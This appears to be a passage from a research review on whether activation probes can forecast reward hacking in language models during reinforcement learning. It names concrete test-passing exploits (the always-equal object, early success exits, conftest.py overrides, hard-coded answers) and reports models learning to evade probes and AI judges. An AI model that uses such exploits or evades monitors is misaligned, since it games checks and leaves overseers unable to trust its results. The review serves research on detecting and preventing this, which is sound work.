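A model might also track how likely its current approach is to succeed. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B using 300 invented conversations. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after every attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph written after the player worked out the rule and subtracted the average activation before the words that satisfied the rule from the average after them.

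The score on this axis was higher when the model wrote that it was confident in a maths answer. It dropped just before the model changed course with a word such as "Wait". Steering the model towards low value made it change course more often, and steering it towards high value made it do so less often.

This could matter for hacking, because a model that gives up on an honest approach has to try something else, which could equally be a hack or a better honest solution. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey did not test for reward hacking.

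The axis also seems to measure something different from task badness, although both are supposed to represent how well a task is going. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the axis in Qwen3.6-27B, its cosine similarity with task badness was 0.00, and it did not separate their stories of success from those of failure (AUROC 0.46). The rebuilt axis was weak even on its own kind of data, at 0.71 compared with over 0.95 in the original study, so a better version might overlap more with task badness.

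The value score can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word then scored higher on the axis, and when the models had to use it in variable names, they wrote code with fewer explanatory comments. Such a score can therefore depend on what earlier training rewarded as well as on how the current run is going.

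### A passing state and a standing trait

Task badness and desperation change from turn to turn, but a model's propensity to hack persists across conversations because it belongs to the weights, which stay the same.

Jhaveri and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the task badness study, measured the effect of a temporary state without steering the model. They rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers up to seven times, or gave it the same number of neutral replies, and then gave it an opportunity to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with something false, or quit.

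The model misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

Probes for frustration and desperation, applied to the reply just before the model had an opportunity to misbehave, helped predict whether it would, even after the researchers controlled for the number of rejections. An AI judge's rating of how frustrated the same reply sounded did not. This is some evidence that activations can help predict misbehaviour when the text doesn't. The comparison is incomplete because the judge rated only frustration, not how likely the model was to cheat.

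Their statistical model can be simplified to show how state and trait combine. If p is the chance of misbehaviour and s is the probe's current score, measured in standard deviations, then:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × s

Here a reflects the model's general tendency to misbehave in that kind of situation, and b is the effect of the passing state. Jhaveri and colleagues estimated b at 0.27 for each probe, so a rise of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by e^0.54, or about 1.7. That would raise a misbehavior rate of 49% to about 62%, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 attempts to only about 1.7 in 10,000.

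Reading s can thus help a developer predict when a model will hack, but not which of two models is more likely to hack. To compare models, the developer needs to know a and would also want to know how strongly each model's state responds to failure, both of which are part of the standing trait.

Jhaveri and colleagues separate the trait from the state by giving different models exactly the same conversation. They fine-tuned five versions of Gemma and had each continue the original model's conversations after seven rejections. One version, trained on its own correct maths solutions retold in a neutral tone, misbehaved 16 percentage points less than the original. It also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so most of the change was in its general tendency rather than its response to rejection.

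The five versions ranked in nearly the same order by frustration score on these shared conversations as by misbehaviour rate. The two with the lowest scores also misbehaved least, in the same order. This suggests that such readings could help compare models if every model gets the same history. But all five versions came from one original model, and most of their opportunities to misbehave did not involve reward hacking.

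Only two of the five also showed a smaller increase in misbehaviour after rejection. Both had become worse at correcting errors in reasoning, similar to how Qwen lost track of failing tests at the highest steering dose.

Comparing average scores can mislead when runs don't share a history. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned models on different amounts of reward hacking and put them in a text game with added exploits, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Among the Qwen models, the one trained only on hacking examples had the highest average hacking score, but the one trained on an even mix of hacking and ordinary examples used the exploits most.

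Wilhelm and Kao also used the hacking score to predict whether the agent's next action would be an exploit, with an AUROC of 0.77. Exploits followed about 2.5% of steps. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk would catch 68% of the exploits, but only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The researchers did not test the predictor on models left out of its training data, so part of its accuracy may reflect which fine-tuned model was playing.

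Temporary states also matter when developers measure a hack rate by sampling, because a test that always begins with a fresh conversation covers only one state. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore recommend including conversations with a history of success or failure. Gemma opened the answer key far more often after seven rejections, so such tests could reveal a tendency in fewer rollouts. They might still miss it in a model that hacks extremely rarely. The studies of task badness and rejection offer little guidance on such models, because the models they used already cheated often enough to study.

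## Do internal signals forecast hacking during training?

To test whether a warning comes before cheating begins, a study has to start with a model that doesn't yet cheat often. In June 2026, Beigi and colleagues tracked a coding model as it went from mostly honest work to hacking in about 65% of its rollouts. Before the hacking rose, the model got better at recognizing when a grader would accept a solution that fails the task, and at explaining why. The researchers call this ability PRIME.

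### Three loopholes and three measurements

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competitive programming problems. The tests ran in pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and a solution could pass them without solving the problem in three ways. It could return the always-equal object, end the test process with a success code, or add a conftest.py file, which pytest loads automatically and which can change how the tests run. The model saw only the problem statement, so it had to find these loopholes by trial and error. The share of solutions passing the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

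PRIME has three components: judging whether a solution meets the task's requirements, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and explaining how the solution could pass the grader while failing the task. Beigi and colleagues measured each component in the model's written reasoning, answers to questions, and activations.

For the written reasoning, two other language models read the training rollouts and scored each component from 0 to 5. For the questions, the researchers showed the model a problem and a finished solution and asked, in plain English, about correctness, acceptance and possible exploits. The same two language models scored the answers. The solutions were the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the scores had to come from a change in the model. The researchers also recorded the model's activations at the last token of each question, before it began to answer.

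The paper calls the questions "direct probes", but unlike linear probes, they don't use activations. The paper's main forecast uses the share of known hacks for which all three of the model's answers score at least 4 out of 5. This report calls that share the question score.

The wording of the questions affects what this score means. The last question asks whether a solution could pass a grader "despite failing the intended task", which suggests a loophole to the model. A good answer shows that the model can recognise a hack when asked to look for one, which is closer to a capability than a propensity.

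The judges are told to give full marks for a clear and well-argued verdict on correctness, even if the verdict is wrong. This may be one reason the score for judging correctness rose so early. The score had already passed the researchers' threshold at step 40, when the model's reasoning still described 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions.

### The order in which the signals appeared

All three components passed their thresholds before hacking became common:

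| | Step in activations | Step in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the grader accepts | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

Beigi and colleagues define the start of sustained hacking as the first checkpoint where the hack rate is at least 25% in two evaluations in a row, which was step 164. Exploit reasoning had appeared in the answers about 60 steps earlier.

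That is a warning of widespread hacking, though, not of the first hack. In the researchers' example, the model was already returning the always-equal object at step 40, long before exploit reasoning passed its threshold in either the answers or the activations. A developer who checked enough rollouts at that point could have found the loophole directly.

About a third of the exploit reasoning that the questions drew out was missing from what the model wrote while solving problems. A monitor that read only this written reasoning would have underestimated how well the model understood the loopholes.

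### Does the score add to the current hack rate?

The question score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the score would correlate with later hacking even if it added no information. The step number would too. A useful forecast has to be more accurate than one based on what the developer can already see.

To test this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. They grouped them by current hack rate and by question score, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

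| Question score | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now in the middle group | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Quiet checkpoints with high scores later reached a hack rate of 37%, while checkpoints with low scores that were already hacking in 15 to 30% of rollouts reached only 25%. Within each column, checkpoints with higher scores also hacked more later. The score therefore helps predict later hacking beyond what the three broad groups of hack rates show.

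The score may still add little to a careful measurement of behaviour. Checkpoints with hack rates of 0.1% and 4.9% both count as quiet, and high-scoring checkpoints are probably nearer the top of that range. They are probably also later in training, with a hack rate that has started to climb. A developer could see both the higher rate and the climb from samples alone. The trend in sampled behaviour can be informative by itself, as it was in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, although that prediction task was easy.

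A stricter test would predict later hacking from the exact hack rate, its recent slope and the step number, then check whether adding the question score improves the prediction. It would use training runs not used to fit the predictor, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are too similar to count as independent evidence.

Sampling may also be enough to detect hacking at the quiet checkpoints. At a hack rate of 1%, a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains about ten hacks. The score is mainly useful here for predicting how soon hacking will become common. The hack rate reached 25% within about 20 steps when the score was 0.55, within about 40 when it was 0.35, and after more than 60 when it was 0.15.

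### A high score without hacking

At step 180, when the hack rate was 40% and the question score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each copy with a different grader. They didn't tell the model about the change.

The copy that the researchers switched to the gold reward kept a question score of about 0.73 even as its hack rate fell to 3%. It had mostly stopped using the loopholes but could still explain them. This fits with how quickly hacking returned when the researchers restored the flawed tests.

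It also shows that a high score doesn't always mean hacking will spread. Under the gold reward, the model rarely hacked and had a high score, just like the checkpoints that went on to hack in 37% of rollouts. But because the grader was honest, it kept hacking in only 3% of rollouts for as long as that grader remained. A high score therefore means that hacking will probably spread soon if the tests have a loophole that training can reward. A developer who doesn't know whether such a loophole exists has good reason to recheck the tests when the score is high.

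In each of three other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. Hacking moved to the one still open, which accounted for 85 to 91% of the hacks in each copy. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the model used it more often. This signal is more specific than the main forecast because it predicts which hack will spread, but the model already knew how to hack when these copies began.

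With random rewards, the question score fell back to about 0.15 over 70 steps. The researchers conclude that the ability persists only under a consistent reward. But random rewards might have made the model worse at answering questions in general, which would also lower the score.

The score is less reliable for comparing different models. After the same training, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest score among the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models compared, at 0.82, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly held back its hacking.

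At the other extreme, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a score of only 0.10 and hacked in 8% of its rollouts. Hacks like these may require some understanding of the grader, but a capable model can have that understanding without using it. Before any such training, the strongest current models could probably answer all three questions well, so their scores would start near the maximum and have little room to rise as a warning.

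### Directions fitted after the hacking began

The activation results have a different problem, because they rely on directions built from a later checkpoint. Beigi and colleagues built the directions at step 200, because high and low scores were both plentiful by then, and applied them unchanged to earlier checkpoints. Each direction is the difference between the mean activation on questions where the model's answer scored 4 or 5 and the mean on questions where it scored 0 or 1.

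Step 200 comes 36 steps after sustained hacking began, so nobody watching the run at step 22 or step 96 could have had these directions. The dates in the table show how the signal developed, not when a developer could have been warned. A developer could build directions in one run and use them in the next, but evidence that this works would have to come from new runs, preferably with new loopholes.

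The directions generalise to some extent. On held-out examples, they detected high-scoring answers with AUROCs of 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting acceptance and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. On exploit families not used to build the directions, the AUROCs were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81 respectively.

Each direction, however, predicts how the judges will score an answer that the model is about to give. That may explain why the activations led the answers by only four to seven steps. Activations and answers are also measured on different scales, so a small change in either threshold could remove the lead. In this experiment, a developer would have lost little by asking the model instead. Activations might be more useful if a model answered such questions dishonestly, but the experiment did not test this.

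To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers removed all three from the activations while the model worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, directions built from shuffled labels, or a direction for success at coding. Accuracy on coding without a grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44.

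The ablation reduced hacks, but it also reduced solutions that passed the flawed tests and partly satisfied the complete ones, and it increased ordinary failures. The directions therefore seem to help the model pass the flawed tests, whether or not it hacks. That makes them relevant to behaviour, but it doesn't show that their scores early in training forecast hacking.

Internal signals may also come before other kinds of misbehaviour. The question score rose about 45 steps before the same model began giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, but the fact that both rose in one kind of training run is weak evidence of a link. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks how activations drift while fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned. Its monitor raised an alarm at or before the change in behaviour in 20 of 24 dangerous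 runs, a count that includes any alarms that came at the same time as the change. The monitor may need recalibrating for a new architecture or training method.

### A direction from everyday sentences

Wu and Tang (April 2026) built their directions from everyday sentences before reinforcement learning began, rather than fitting them afterward. When they rebuilt the directions after training, the new ones had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals.

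The two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, stopped trying to overwrite their tests and later tried again with more success. This rebound happened in all five runs of each model, after an honest phase from about step 10 to step 25.

The rebound seems to depend on how often honest solutions are rewarded. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking.

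This pattern could mislead anyone who forecasts from the hack rate alone, because the falling number of attempts during the honest phase would have looked like an improvement. An internal signal that stayed high through that phase would be valuable. Wu and Tang scored rollouts at every step on three candidate directions.

In one sentence pair for the shortcut direction, a metric rewards closing support tickets. One speaker decides to close them without fixing anything, and the other decides to fix the problems. The deception pairs contrast hiding one's intentions with being open about them, and the evaluation-awareness pairs contrast someone who thinks they are being tested with someone absorbed in the task.

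The shortcut score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97. Control directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57. Deception scores rose slightly as hacking spread, but the scores for hacks and honest rollouts overlapped heavily. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed almost flat in Llama.

The sentence pairs suggest why. Both speakers in the ticket example know about the metric, so subtracting one sentence from the other removes the metric and leaves the decision to exploit it. In the pairs for evaluation awareness, the sentences differ in whether they mention a test. Every coding rollout involves a grader, so that direction would do little to separate honest rollouts from hacking ones. Deception may be a poor match because a model can replace the tests openly. Wu and Tang similarly conclude that the models represent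 hacking mainly as taking an easy opportunity.

There is no sign that the shortcut score rose before the hack rate, so the result supports using the direction to detect hacking without needing examples of it, but not to forecast it. Hacks in this environment are also easy to detect directly, because a program can check whether the submitted code redefines the test function.

### Using a detector inside training

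If a detector works while hacking is still rare, a developer can use it to change the training instead of just watching. Wu and Tang reduced the reward of rollouts with high shortcut scores. If r is the original reward and z is how far the rollout's score is above its group's average, in standard deviations, the new reward in their better version is:

r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z)) when z is above 0, and r′ = r otherwise

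Here σ is the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A successful hack earned a reward of 3.5, while code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. With α = 1, a hack one standard deviation above average still earned 3.5 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.94, which is more than failing the tests earned. With α = 2, it earned about −1.6. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's final hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

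Without a penalty, the rate was 99.9%. A penalty based on the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, lowered it to 31.6%, so the direction's advantage over reading the output was modest. The paper describes taking the score at the last token of the prompt, but all rollouts in a group share a prompt and would then have equal scores and no penalty. The scores presumably came from the rollouts instead.

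Wong and colleagues compared two ways of using a detector on Qwen3-4B, which could also overwrite its tests. A penalty subtracts reward from rollouts the detector flags, while screening leaves them out of the training update. In a first round of experiments in December 2025, they ran each combination of method and detector three times. With perfect labels, the penalty kept hacking near 0% and screening kept it to 0.9%. With a linear probe, no penalised run learned to hack, but one of the three screened runs did. With a language model as judge, which was right only about half the time during training, the penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three screened runs learned to hack.

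The follow-up in November 2026 used ten runs per condition and trained for twice as long. This time, most runs with a probe or judge penalty learned to hack. The detectors had also changed. The earlier probe was trained on hacks of the same general kind, but the new one was trained on other data, and the new judge's prompt did not describe the loophole.

Wong and colleagues' probe worked much better when they trained it on rollouts from three runs that had learned to hack. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, none of them hacked, and the probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs. But this approach requires letting a model learn the hack first. Jiang and colleagues also trained their detector on labelled shortcuts, and using it as a strong penalty cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%.

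A model can get past a probe in two ways. It can write hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, or its activations can change so that the same text gets a lower score than it did before training. Wong and colleagues measured the second effect by running the original and trained models on the same responses and comparing the probe's scores. In the penalised runs, the model first learned hacks that the probe missed. The activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant.

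Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable as a warning. In the seven new runs, the probe's scores for identical text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though hacking stayed suppressed. A drop in scores therefore doesn't show that the tendency to hack has weakened by the same amount. Screening with a probe did not cause this shift, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. A developer who wants both a penalty and a trustworthy forecast would do better to use a separate detector for each, though this may not be enough, because models that learned to fool one language-model judge also fooled three others that played no part in their training.

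### When honest work pays

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping correct labels at random. The simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones with similar or higher accuracy, because random errors give the model no pattern to exploit. With a detector that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.8.

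After allowing for false alarms, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 3.2 if it is correct and 0.2 if it runs but fails. If the model solves a share s of the problems, honest attempts therefore average 0.2 + 3s. At a solve rate of 35%, that is 1.25, compared with 0.8 for hacking. If the solve rate is below 20%, hacking has the higher average reward, even with this detector.

The experiments fit this arithmetic. Without a detector, all of Wong and colleagues' runs learned to hack on problems the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only 60% did on an easier set that it initially solved 49% of the time. Across all conditions, hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Wu and Tang saw the same dependence on difficulty in the rebound.

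The order of the problems also affects when hacking starts. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, ordering problems from easy to hard led to hacking sooner than many other orders did, possibly because correct solutions became scarce just as hacks were spreading. Their simulator helped them choose four orders that delayed the start of hacking by 97% on average, compared with four standard ones.

A reading from one checkpoint can't reflect problems the model hasn't seen yet. Neither the question score nor the shortcut score measures how often honest work will succeed on those problems. A forecast based on either score would probably improve if it also used the solve rate, which developers already record.

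## Can a reading taken before reinforcement learning predict its outcome?

A developer who wants a forecast before reinforcement learning begins may have no examples of reward hacking to build a direction from, because no checkpoint has learned to hack yet. Beigi and colleagues built their directions from a checkpoint that was already hacking, and Wong and colleagues fitted their most successful probe to rollouts from checkpoint 400 of runs that had learned to hack.

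The arithmetic experiment also tested a different kind of prediction. Its reading at the last token of the prompt, which performed near chance, was about individual answers. A developer choosing between starting models has to compare readings from different models to predict which one will learn to hack in the planned environment.

### Comparing readings across models

Raw scores from two models have no common unit. Suppose a shortcut direction gives neutral text an average score of 5 in model A, with a standard deviation of 1, and an average of 40 in model B, with a standard deviation of 10. A coding prompt then scores 7 in A and 50 in B. The raw score is far higher in B, but it is only one standard deviation above normal there, compared with two in A. The usual correction is:

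z = (s − m)/d

The standardised score is z = (s − m)/d, where s is the raw score and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's scores on neutral text. This removes differences of scale between models, but it doesn't show that a z of 2 means the same tendency in two models. One model might represent shortcuts more distinctly without being more inclined to take them. Researchers would still have to check the standardised scores against what several models later do.

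Directions are also hard to compare. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions in a base model with those in a model distilled from it. In one case, the raw cosine similarity ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on how the data was split, because a few very large activation values dominate the calculation.

A developer could build a new direction in each model from the same texts, or carry one direction over from model A to model B. Suppose a matrix M converts A's activations into B's, so that h_B = M h_A. Adding a steering vector v to A's activation then corresponds to adding Mv to B's. A probe w must instead be converted to (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores in B as in A. The two conversions agree for every direction only if M preserves lengths and angles, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses separate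 rules to carry probing and steering directions between models.

The choice of text matters as well. If each model writes its own answers, a difference in scores may come from the answers or from how the models process them. Let S(m, t) be the average score when model m processes text t. The difference between B on its own text and A on its own text splits into two parts:

S(B, t_B) − S(A, t_A) = [S(A, t_B) − S(A, t_A)] + [S(B, t_B) − S(A, t_B)]

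The first bracket changes the text and keeps the model fixed, and the second does the reverse. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses the same kind of split to compare checkpoints. The second bracket matters more for early warning, because a monitor that reads the answers might detect whatever is in the first.

Behavioural rates are easier to compare because they share a scale. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often they did so in others. After a standard transformation of the rates, the models fell roughly on the same line for each pair of subjects. A line fitted to four models explained a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth model's sycophancy and 67% of the variation in its unsafe advice. But these forecasts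 start from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so they can't replace a reading taken before training.

### Predicting the effect of fine-tuning from its data

The best-known forecast of a behaviour change from a model's internals is for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed directions in a model's activations for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, they prompted the model to show it or suppress it, then subtracted the mean activations for the second set of answers from those for the first.

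To forecast what a dataset would do, they compared its answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the answer in the dataset, yᵢ′ the model's own answer, and a(x, y) the average activation over an answer, the projection difference for n examples is:

ΔP = (1/n) × Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v̂

If the dataset's answers score 6 on average for a trait and the model's own answers score 2, the difference, ΔP, is 4, which predicts that training will strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own score corrects for prompts, such as requests for stories about villains, that would produce high scores whatever the dataset taught.

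Chen and colleagues found that datasets with larger projection differences tended to produce models with more of the trait. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along each vector, and this shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the models showed the trait afterwards. The shift can't be measured until after fine-tuning, so only the projection difference is a forecast.

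The result may occur because fine-tuning partly works like steering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector lies along a trait direction, fine-tuning and steering do the same thing.

The trait directions can also exist long before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found usable directions for traits such as evil 0.22% of the way through OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished model, even though the earliest had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. A developer may therefore be able to find a relevant direction before observing any hacks. But if most models have such a direction, finding it does little to help predict which of them will learn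 to hack.

### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues' forecast requires the training answers in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces them during training. A developer could sample rollouts from the starting model and check whether the rewarded ones score higher on a hacking direction than the others. If the sample contains no hacks, however, this comparison mostly describes honest solutions and omits the rollouts that matter for the forecast.

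Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also work by adding fixed vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one added vector per layer. On grade-school maths problems, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% when training could change all the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two methods reached the same accuracy. However, training produced the vectors, so nobody could have read them beforehand, and the reported effect was on maths ability, not on a propensity to cheat.

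Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also have different side effects. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time and measured how the others changed. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning correlated with those of GRPO at only 0.42. The best predictor of GRPO's side effects on a model was its side effects on other models, at 0.63. A result like Chen and colleagues' therefore needs a separate test under reinforcement learning.

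In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict behaviour after it. They recorded models' activations on evaluation questions, then fine-tuned the models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. The earlier activations explained 20 to 50% of the variation across questions in how aligned the fine-tuned models' answers were.

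This shows that some questions are predictably more vulnerable than others, but not which of several models will change most. The fine-tuning was again supervised rather than reinforcement learning. The activations also represent what each question is about, so a program given only the text of the questions might predict much of the same variation.

### Documents that change what a model later learns

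To test a probe for a latent tendency, researchers need models whose tendencies differ for a known reason. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic made such models for their 2025 paper *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* by continuing to pretrain several models on invented documents. One set of documents described a world in which Claude always hacks when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets used the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, but neither contained examples of it.

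The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to hack, such as writing a persuasive review of a flawed phone:

| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The first set of documents did not raise hacking in one of the mid-sized models, and the second did not lower it in the smallest model. More realistic training afterwards weakened the effects and removed most of the worst behaviour, including nearly all attempts to overwrite tests.

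A smaller experiment in the appendix bears more directly on early warning. After supervised training to be helpful, reasoning about maximising reward was rare in all the models. Hu and colleagues then put them through reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks as well as intended solutions. Hacking increased in every model, but the models that had been trained on the "Claude hacks" documents now reasoned about reward much more often than the others, a difference that had hardly shown in their behaviour before reinforcement learning.

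A probe that could find this difference before reinforcement learning would be evidence of a latent tendency. Hu and colleagues did not report testing such a probe, and no published study appears to have tested one on their models. Such a probe might, however, only recognise which documents a model had seen, without measuring how it would respond to a flawed grader. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could use activations to work out what models had learned from invented documents.

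### Forecasts that use only behaviour

A probe would also have to beat forecasts based on samples, and these have improved. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept meaningless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it:

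exposure = number of rollouts per step × propensity × acceptance rate

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times.

Models learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, and exposure again correctly predicted the first pattern in all six. But it didn't predict changes after that, and in three of those runs a pattern with lower exposure later took over.

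These tendencies were already visible in samples, however, because Lyu and colleagues had added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, too few for training to pick up in 300 steps. After the fine-tuning, 4,000 samples were enough to measure the patterns that mattered.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied when training picks up a rare action. They trained tiny language models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. If qᵢ is the chance that one attempt at problem i makes the switch and wins, and each group contains N attempts, the expected number of groups with a success is:

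Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

One run in ten learned to switch when about 10 such groups were expected over the run. Half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. Most runs learned the switch for every puzzle rule or for none, and two runs with the same settings could end differently. Even a perfect reading of a starting model can therefore give only the probability of each outcome.

Activations could be useful when a hack is too rare to appear in samples but might still be learned in training. In the earlier example, a hack with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 20 times during training but probably not at all in 10,000 rollouts beforehand. Those 20 hacks would nearly always fall in separate groups, so if the puzzle results applied, the run would have between a one-in-ten and an even chance of learning the hack. The exact odds depend on the training method and the model, but the developer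 couldn't calculate them from a sample with no hacks.

An internal reading could help by estimating that tiny probability better than importance sampling does. It might also show how readily a rewarded hack would spread to other tasks, which Deng and colleagues estimate from earlier training runs. In one of their environments, the model could see some of the tests. At first, many of the solutions that passed only those tests were ordinary mistakes and few contained hard-coded answers, but hard-coded answers eventually dominated. A single count of these solutions would not distinguish the mistakes from the hard-coded answers.

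### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study appears to have recorded activations from several models before reinforcement learning, trained the models in the same exploitable environment, and compared forecasts based on the activations with forecasts based on sampling. Outcomes in existing experiments vary enough to make such a study worthwhile. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a separate set of coding problems rose from 3% and 4% to 38% and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% just before reinforcement learning and rose to only 17%.

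The experiment would need many starting models. Golechha and colleagues' four are too few, because both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models did not. Any direction that distinguished the two families would appear to predict hacking perfectly. Even without this confound, a random ranking would place both hacking models above the other two one time in six. With six models of each kind, the chance of a perfect ranking falls to 1 in 924.

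Twelve models would be a reasonable minimum for testing whether a reading predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning, and showing that one good forecast beats another would probably take more. Some could be made by fine-tuning copies of one model on different documents about hacking, or on sets of solutions that contain different small shares of hacks. Others should come from different model families. Every model should produce no hacks in, say, 10,000 rollouts before reinforcement learning, which should then be run about five separate times from each model because chance affects the result.

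All the models would work on the same programming problems, in the same order, with a flawed grader for training and a secure one for measuring hacks. The problems should be about equally hard for every model. Otherwise, a reading might predict hacking only because it reflects which models can solve the problems honestly. A second set of runs with the grader's loophole closed would show whether the reading predicts hacking or just how much training changes a model.

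The researchers would build the direction from texts that contain no hacks by the models under test, such as Wu and Tang's everyday sentences. They would score the same texts in every model, standardise the scores, and record their predictions before training. They could choose the layer and the pooling method using runs with two loopholes, such as returning an object that always compares equal and ending the test process early. The final test should use models that were not used to make those choices and a different kind of loophole, such as hard-coding the answers to visible tests.

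The competing forecast would get the same compute. It should use the best available sampling method, the grader's acceptance rate, the model's solve rate, and the model's answers to loophole questions like those Beigi and colleagues asked.

| Result on new models and a new loophole | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Adding the internal reading clearly improves the sampling forecast | Activations contain early information about hacking that these samples miss |
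| The reading predicts well, but adds nothing to the sampling forecast | Activations reflect the tendency, but a developer doesn't need them to see it |
| The reading works only for models trained on invented documents | The direction probably detects the documents |
| The reading works only for the loopholes used to choose it | The warning won't cover a loophole that nobody has anticipated |
| The reading does no better than chance | This direction doesn't measure the tendency, though another might |

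The compute needed would be manageable. Lyu and colleagues' main runs took an average of 4.8 hours on one GPU, so 60 runs of that size would take about 290 GPU-hours. Deng and colleagues' coding runs averaged about 28 GPU-hours, so 60 of those would take roughly 1,700.

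## Does steering reveal a tendency or create one?

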